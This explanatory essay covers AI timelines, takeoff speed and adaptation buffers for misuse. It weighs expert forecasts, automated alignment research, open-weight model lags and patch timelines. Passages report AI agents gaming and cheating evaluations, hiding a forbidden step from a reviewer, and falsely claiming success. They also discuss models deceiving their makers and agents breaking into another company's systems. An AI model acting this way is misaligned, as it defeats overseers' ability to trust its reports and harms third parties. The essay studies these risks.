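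Yudkowsky adds that even the people building a technology may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks such statements mainly mean "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

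Yudkowsky's examples show that a confident expert can be wrong shortly before the event, and a planner who waits for experts to become worried depends on them being right in time. The examples are famous surprises, so they don't show how often experts are surprised, and he acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

A commenter on the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 appears. If AI had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 23% chance of arriving within five years. Forecasters would never see it getting nearer, so they would gain nothing by waiting for a better forecast.

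The die example is exaggerated, because real forecasts of AI do change as evidence comes in. They have moved a long way since 2017, but even people who expect AI soon still give ranges that cover decades, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that the date would remain unclear. He also thought that people would be embarrassed to suggest AI was as little as 10 years away until very near the end. That claim looks wrong, unless the end is very near, because in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, publicly said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

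The computer scientist Oren Etzioni takes the opposite view and expects "canaries", achievements that would show that human-level AI was approaching. The forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that there may not be enough time to prepare after they appear. A canary is useful only if it appears before the last date on which work could start and still finish in time. If a defence takes ten years and the canary gives three years' notice, people who wait for it will start seven years late. Anyone who proposes a canary should therefore say how much notice it would give, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested.

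MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people can either act without an alarm or fail to act, and that those who wait will, at best, start too late to help much. This is too pessimistic about defences that take only months, but a late start is a serious problem for defences that take years.

Governments face the same difficulty with evidence about harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts to summarise what is known about AI's capabilities and risks. The law firm Wiggin describes what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which AI advances quickly but evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may hold back innovation, but if they wait for enough evidence, they may act too late.

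The dilemma is worst for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, but some preparation is neither expensive nor hard to reverse. A government can hire inspectors, test AI systems and decide which results would trigger stricter rules before it knows whether it needs those rules. Suppose setting up a regulator takes three years and convincing evidence arrives two years before the danger. A government that starts only then will be a year late, while one that already has trained staff and legal powers might need only a few months.

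## Would a slow AI takeoff leave time to prepare during it?

Even if people don't know when dangerous AI will arrive, a slow takeoff may give them time to prepare while it happens. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and it could last a week or several decades. If it lasts long enough, researchers could study the real systems instead of guessing what they will be like, and could use those systems to help them prepare.

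Forecasts of when AI will reach human level cover only the time before takeoff. If takeoff is five years away and lasts another five, people have ten years before AI is far beyond them. If takeoff is nine years away and lasts a week, they have about nine years, but only the last week to work with AI that has reached human level.

### How long is a takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds of AI takeoff in his book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts lists them, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. People could at most carry out existing plans during a fast takeoff, but during a slow one they could found a research field and train a generation of students.

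Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At today's growth of roughly 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition may therefore be only moderate by Bostrom's, and two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may disagree by decades about how long it will last.

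The definition also implies less warning than it seems to. The four years are counted from the start of the doubling, when growth may still look fairly ordinary. Anyone who waits for the four-year doubling to finish before preparing may start after the one-year doubling has already begun.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that output can also be a late signal, because AI may improve steadily for years while it is still a tiny part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.01% of world output and its output grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 3.1% in the first year, 3.9% in the second, 11% in the third, 78% in the fourth and 425% in the fifth. AI's growth rate is constant, but someone watching only the total would see little change for two years. This takeoff isn't slow by Christiano's definition, because a one-year doubling starts before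 any four-year doubling is complete.

Christiano argues that a slow takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before anyone builds the most powerful ones. Yudkowsky objects that the effects come sooner only relative to the date of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slow takeoff might bring large effects in 2034 and a fast one none until 2040. But if the fast takeoff happened in 2032 instead, its effects would come first.

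Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether useful warnings are likely. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of a powerful AI to be easier to build and almost as useful. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a much more general mind.

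AI systems well short of superintelligence now do valuable work, including some research. This fits Christiano's expectation but doesn't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would react sensibly to large early effects. He notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries didn't scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

Takeoff speed affects who does alignment research. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a slow takeoff would make many alignment problems visible first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies ordinary reasons to work on them. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so most of the research has to come from people who already worry about it.

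### Estimates and the feedback loop behind them

One earlier estimate comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, who modelled how more computing power and better software would advance AI. According to the summary in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. On those figures, a defence that takes five years to prepare would have to be started at least a year before AI could do 20% of jobs to be ready for significantly superhuman AI.

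The time left to prepare depends largely on whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research that improves AI. Better AI speeds up the research, but further improvements also become harder to find. Suppose AI's ability takes a year to double the first time. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the first five take 2.8 years in total, and progress keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit. If each takes 30% more time, progress gradually slows, and the first five take 9 years.

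Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how fast AI would progress through software improvements alone after it had fully automated AI research. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. Their estimates depend on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Nobody has measured any of these for a fully automated laboratory, so the percentages are informed guesses.

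Under either estimate, takeoff would last years or less. That leaves time for some preparation, but far too little for a programme like Australia's submarines.

### The case for leaving work until then

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may eventually become much smarter than people, but doubts that this justifies much effort today. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he compares AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in many ways smarter, yet they stay mostly under control. Laws, competition, social norms and politics restrain them, and owners who lose control of them lose money. Outsiders therefore don't need to understand how every firm manages its staff. Hanson sees no reason why AI should be different, and since people know so little about future systems, he would mostly wait and deal with problems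 as they appear.

Hanson's exception is "foom", a sudden and local takeoff. A small team finds an improvement to its AI that helps find more improvements, and within hours to months the AI is better at innovating or stealing than the rest of the world combined. Laws and competition could not restrain it then, so people would have to make the design safe beforehand. Foom requires one small group to outgrow everyone else, including rival AI teams, which Hanson thinks is unlikely. He stresses that smart machines arriving soon, or even very fast growth across the whole economy, would not be enough.

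In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that money spent now can't be spent later, when people will know more about the problem. Anyone who wants to spend it now therefore needs a compelling reason.

Developers' incentives cover only their own losses, which leaves a gap in the argument. A company worth $1 trillion would bear at most 1% of the damage from an accident that cost the world $100 trillion, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention. Lawmakers ordinarily handle this by making firms pay for harm and by learning from past disasters, but neither works if the world can't recover from the first disaster. Hanson's organisations are also an uncertain guide because people run them, and a firm whose managers want to destroy the world can't easily find staff. Christiano doubts that takeoff will be sudden but still considers work on alignment urgent.

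The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more time for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factory owners, for example, gained relatively little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, instead of drastic measures against superintelligence.

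Slow adoption gives people time to deal with harms that come from widespread use, such as lost jobs or bad medical advice. It may give them little time to deal with a system that causes harm from inside its developer's own computers. Yudkowsky agrees that regulation and bureaucracy hold back adoption, but draws the opposite conclusion, that the economy may look normal until shortly before the catastrophe because weaker AI will not have had time to transform it. Resilience is useful on either view, but it takes years to build, so the work should start before takeoff.

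### Can AI do the safety research?

The most appealing reason to wait is that AI itself may do much of the preparation. If thousands of AI systems will be able to do this research in five years, a year of one person's work on the same problems now may hardly matter.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI systems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and build on them. They continued for up to 48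 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a model's score on a test from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five tests, which is zero if any one score fails to improve. They never saw the test questions, and could not copy answers from a stronger AI or use methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

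The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents didn't know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests mattered, because methods developed against a single test didn't work reliably elsewhere. In another experiment, agents spent a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and reduced all ten faults together.

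Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and for all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

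This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test their ideas and improve the ones that failed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the luckiest would score about 13 points above average. The unseen test is better evidence that the improvements are real.

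The agents were also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored, and other cases may have gone undetected. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

The agents had a lot of help that they would not have with a new danger. People had already identified each fault, agreed on what it looked like and built several tests for it. Chen and colleagues chose such problems deliberately, so their results show that AI can do a useful part of safety research quickly and cheaply, but not that it can identify the faults of a system unlike any before it or judge whether that system is safe overall.

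Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on that judgement in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the work each time. They argue that this plan could fail disastrously even if no AI tries to sabotage it, because parts of the work have no clear criterion of success and people are systematically bad at judging them.

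One such part is deciding what a test shows about how a system would behave in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining evidence. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time, all five miss it about one time in 3,000. But if half of each test's errors come from a shared mistaken assumption that makes all the tests fail together, all five miss it about one time in ten. A team that overlooks the shared assumption will underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous system by a factor of hundreds, even though its figures for the individual tests are right.

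Human researchers make these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find, partly because training rewards AI for work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes they notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Current systems already give some cause for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

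In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake may lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how to train AI for work that people can't easily check. One approach is to train it on easier tasks and predict how well the skill carries over, and another is to break a hard judgement into pieces that people can check. Neither works reliably yet. This research has to come before AI does most of the safety work, so leaving it to the AI would make little sense.

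### "Endgame safety"

Some safety researchers use "endgame safety" to mean work done just before dangerous AI appears, or shortly after. Few people deny that some work has to happen then. For example, nobody can check the code of a system that doesn't exist yet, and building it will probably reveal unexpected problems.

A slow takeoff would not by itself justify leaving most work until then. Researchers late in the takeoff will know much more about the technology, but they may have to finish before a less careful competitor releases something similar. Experienced colleagues will be scarce because everyone will be hiring at once. New concepts and tools mostly have to be developed one step after another, and it can take years to persuade a field of a counterintuitive idea.

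They may also find a problem without knowing how to solve it. Someone who catches an AI deceiving its makers might train it until tests no longer detect the deception, and end up with an AI that deceives more skilfully. If the solution is to abandon the design and start again, the discovery comes too late to be much use. Early research could have influenced which design the company chose.

The strength of this case depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In ten years, researchers could rebuild a bad design and hire and train new people, but in six months they could do neither. The argument about competitors is strong for either length of takeoff, unless developers agree to slow down.

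### What later AI can and can't take over

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the same question to problems beyond alignment. Safe superintelligent AI could help with almost everything else, so perhaps people should work only on making it safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some tasks. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster, and most preparation for nanotechnology can probably wait because the technology will come late.

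They give several reasons why other work can't wait:

| Reason to start early | Example |
|---|---|
| The danger comes before AI that can deal with it | A leader uses moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country |
| An early decision sets a lasting precedent | Countries negotiate a new agreement on the use of outer space |
| The work takes years even with AI's help | Voters or company boards replace irresponsible leaders |
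| A deal is possible only while nobody knows who will win | The US and China promise to share the benefits of superintelligence |
| Early work makes AI's help available sooner | Governments change their rules so that officials can use advanced AI securely |
| Early work affects what kind of help AI gives | Developers set standards for when an AI adviser should refuse a politician's request |
| Early choices affect who gets the help | Developers plan for wide access, not just access for a few company heads |

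Forethought expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. The previous important one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If the next one lasts as long, its rules could still apply when AI makes it possible to settle other planets.

The deal between the US and China depends on how each country values power. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, even though the average is the same. Once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from sharing and could break its promise. Forethought admits that making such promises credible is very difficult. AI might help enforce them, but that help would be too late for the deal if it came only after one side had won.

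With seven reasons to choose from, someone could justify starting almost anything early. A rough calculation helps to separate the cases. Divide a task into a part that AI can't speed up, which takes a years, and a part that it can, which would take people b years. If AI makes the second part k times faster, a task left until takeoff needs

a + b/k years

and it is safe to leave it only if takeoff lasts at least that long. Imagine a takeoff of two years in which AI works ten times as fast as people. A drug search with half a year of unavoidable trials and ten years of other research would take 1.5 years, so it can wait. A treaty with three years of negotiation and one year of technical work would take 3.1 years, so diplomats would have to start at least 1.1 years before takeoff. Even infinitely fast AI would save them only another five weeks.

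By the same calculation, some early work saves little time later. A year of human research on the drug saves only about five weeks, whereas a year of negotiating the treaty saves a full year. The figures are invented, and people may misjudge which part of a task AI can speed up. For instance, AI might shorten negotiations by drafting compromises, though it can't shorten an elected leader's term.

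Nobody knows how long takeoff will last, so people also have to choose which length to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest aiming today's safety research at a fast takeoff, because people will do less safety work in total if takeoff is fast, just as they will if AI arrives early. They also suggest taking opportunities to make a slow takeoff more likely.

### Making takeoff longer

One proposal is to start takeoff sooner so that it lasts longer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Today's developers may be unusually cautious, and advanced AI needs so much computing power that it is obvious who is building it. If computing power keeps growing while AI research stands still, a later breakthrough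 could use all the spare power at once and cause a sudden jump. A ban on large training runs could have the same effect. Forethought mentions the similar possibility that improving software now would leave fewer improvements for AI to make in a rush later.

A takeoff that starts in eight years and lasts two leaves ten years to prepare, while one that starts in ten years and lasts one leaves eleven. The slower takeoff gives people an extra year with the real systems but two fewer years beforehand, so it is better only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two years before it. That may be true for testing, but not for a theory or treaty that needs all eleven years.

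The bigger difficulty is that nobody can be confident of getting the extra year. Bringing takeoff forward certainly gives up time beforehand, but a longer takeoff depends on whether computing power, software or something else turns out to be the main limit. Slowing AI once takeoff has begun doesn't require giving up any of that earlier time.

Forethought suggests two ways to do that. A country or group of countries with a large lead could use some of it to work on safety without being overtaken. Governments could also require developers to test systems for dangerous abilities before release, though this would probably need international agreement, because otherwise the rules would mainly help the countries that ignored them. It might also help to agree beforehand on what marks the start of the takeoff, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers, so that people don't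 get used to each small advance and never respond.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development enough to gain an extra year or two. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators without waiting for others to act, which fits the view that a company can't safely slow down alone.

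Shorter pauses have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in September, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while to fix a specific problem, but they are weak evidence that several companies would stop for a year over a danger none of them had yet seen.

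Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares these dangers with the risk from AI, using rough numbers. It estimates a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. It assumes that each year of alignment research reduces this chance by about one percentage point. Ord estimates that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe in a century, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. All natural risks together add about a tenth of that.

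On these figures, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI about 1,000 times as much as it increases the risk from nuclear war. Even if a year of research achieved only a tenth as much, delay would be clearly better. The best argument for hurrying is that new technologies, such as engineered viruses, might become dangerous before there is a safe superintelligence to help control them. These technologies would have to add about one percentage point of risk a year to cancel the benefit of delay. The one-point figure for alignment is a personal guess, and it assumes people spend the year on alignment.

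The value of an extra year therefore depends on how people use it. In the earlier example, the drug search already fits into a two-year takeoff, so a third year wouldn't affect whether it finished in time. The treaty would still be five weeks late with one extra year, but would be on time with two. In safety research, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI could use the time to reduce faults that people already know how to test for. The work that Bowkis and colleagues describe, finding out how to check what those tests leave out, probably needs the extra time more.

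## How much notice does a new AI capability give before it spreads?

Some dangers from AI begin when a capability reaches people who will misuse it. Usually a few companies have the capability first, so everyone else gets some notice before it spreads. Toner calls this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

The first system with a new capability needs so much computing power that only a handful of developers can build it. The cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In the meantime, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

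Toner thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would fail and threaten people's freedom. Governments can keep track of the most advanced systems at any time, because these are always expensive and few. They would have a much harder time keeping one fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

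She supports delaying the spread for a while and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Either would lengthen the buffer, which she wants people to use for large defensive projects, such as helping power companies rework their security or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. She doesn't promise this will work, and she is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances very fast and several such threats arrive within a few years.

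### How far behind are open models?

Most measurements of the interval compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can copy it and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

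Epoch AI scores open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The best open-weight models since January 2026 lagged by an average of four months. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the lag of any single model is very uncertain.

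In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

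The US government's counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier overall than in hacking. CAISI (2026) had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, twice the average lag Epoch AI found for open models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives the newest figure, which covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

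| Measurement | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

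These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the lag has shortened on its tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the general lag was about three months in October 2025, so it has grown slightly. Barry's figure is at the top of AISI's range but comes from different tests.

A lag in months can also hide large differences between skills. In July, UK AISI / CAISI tested whether a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, could turn each of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into an attack. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one out of ten attempts.

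AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. For example, the results don't show how soon an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI also warns that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

### How long do repairs take?

The main defence against AI that is good at hacking is to fix software flaws before attackers use them. Someone has to find each flaw, the supplier has to write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch.

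By custom, someone who finds a serious flaw gives the supplier up to 90 days to issue a fix before making the flaw public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Installing the fix may take much longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test a fix first in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require a temporary shutdown. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't fixed yet.

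Suppose the supplier takes the full 90 days to release a fix. A fast organisation then installs it within 14 days, and a slow one takes 180. (The installation times are invented.) Suppose also that defenders find the flaw as soon as a closed model makes this possible, and that attackers can find and use it only once an open model catches up. The slack is then as follows.

| Organisation | Preparation time | Slack with a 4-month interval | Slack with a 7-month interval |
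|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 104 days | 16 days | 106 days |
| Slow | 270 days | −150 days | −60 days |

With the shorter interval, the fast organisation is on time only if defenders find the flaw within about two weeks. The slow one is late in both cases, but the longer interval cuts its exposure from 150 days to 60. It could gain the same 90 days by installing fixes in three months instead of six, which would also make it faster with every later flaw.

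A fix for a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. Working out an attack from a fix used to take scarce expertise, which gave some protection to organisations that were slow to install fixes. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Axios reports that the slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours to build. Digital Today describes two flaws in other programs that attackers used about 10 and 20 hours after the flaws became public.

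If a warning lasts 20 hours, a fix that takes 14 days to install is about 13 days late. While only a few trusted groups have a model with this capability, few attackers can exploit that delay. Once an open model has the same capability, many more can exploit it every time a supplier publishes a fix. The time before then is a chance both to repair existing flaws and to shorten the time that every future repair will take. Making future repairs faster may be worth more, for the same reason that a faster response can be worth more than a longer warning.

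Some delays are beyond the user's control. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before they ship the update that contains them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user who installed every update within a minute would still have been exposed, and only the developers could have eliminated the delay.

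### Does staged release buy time?

A developer can release a dangerous capability in stages, first to people who will use it for defence and later, if at all, to others. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason for the limited release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* puts the number of these partners at roughly 50.

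Finding a flaw is only the first of the three steps, and the evidence on the other two is less encouraging. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, keeps a public register of software flaws reported by security companies and university laboratories. On 18 August 2026 it listed 2,436 flaws, of which 53 were public and the rest secret, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. This suggests that repair is now the bottleneck, although the figures don't measure how slowly suppliers work, because some of the secret flaws may already have fixes and many may have been reported recently. If suppliers can repair 1,000 flaws a month, a five-month buffer is long enough to repair half of the 10,000, however quickly AI found them. Doubling the number of people writing fixes would then help as much as doubling the buffer.

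Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the buffer for Mythos Preview has ended because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without human help. The buffer would then have lasted four to five months, from April to about the end of August. Barry's figure suggests a longer buffer. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind when Z.ai announced it in August, it matched closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement warrants some caution, but both claims may be true, because an open model can build complete exploits and still do it less often or less well.

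Anthropic's restrictions did not stop Z.ai from building GLM-5.3, though they may have made it harder for rivals to learn from Mythos Preview's answers. Their main effect was to keep attackers from using Mythos Preview itself, which would have ended the buffer early. A developer that restricts its own model can't delay someone else from freely releasing a similar one.

An open-weight developer can delay the spread of a new capability only until it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks is enough time for a fast organisation to install an existing fix, but not for a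 supplier that needs 90 days to write one.

OpenAI placed longer-lasting restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. It began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

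Suppose a tester used Astra to find a flaw on the first day. Given the times above, the fast organisation would be safe by mid-December and the slow one at the end of May 2027. If open models take four to seven months to match Astra, they will catch up between early January and early April. The restriction would then give the fast organisation enough time, provided that no other developer releases a similar model without restrictions first. The slow organisation would also need faster repairs.

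### Could the real interval be shorter?

The measurements start when a closed developer releases a model and end when an open-weight model performs as well. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because they might steal a closed model or get past its safeguards. Toner also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

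Other evidence suggests that the interval is longer than it looks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But when Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws planted in public code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that nobody has found before. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear how much memorisation distorts the comparison between open and closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports that Epoch AI and CAISI test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers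 train them to use.

The interval can also begin earlier than it does in the measurements. Toner counts it from the first clear forecast of a capability. In 2025 she thought it had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. With hacking, a six-month forecast would raise the slow organisation's slack from −150 days to 30, but the extra months would be useful only for general preparation, such as replacing old systems or practising faster updates, because nobody can repair a flaw before finding it.

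### Harm before release, and defenders without access

Toner's argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful about adaptation as a defence against AI systems that escape human control. The adaptation buffer gives no notice of harm caused by a developer's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. The attack came from inside a leading developer, so counting the months until an open-weight model could do the same would not have helped Hugging Face decide when to prepare. For this kind of danger, containment and testing have to be ready before the developer first runs the system.

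The same attack is an argument against restricting defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

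Whether an open or a restricted release helps more may depend on the defender. A security team that can act within hours may gain a great deal from a model it can run immediately on its own machines, without sending confidential code to another company. A hospital depends mostly on its suppliers for fixes, so it gains more if those suppliers get the model months before attackers do. A restricted release is most likely to hurt people who maintain widely used software but aren't among the chosen partners, because they have to write the fixes and may not get a capable model until attackers do.
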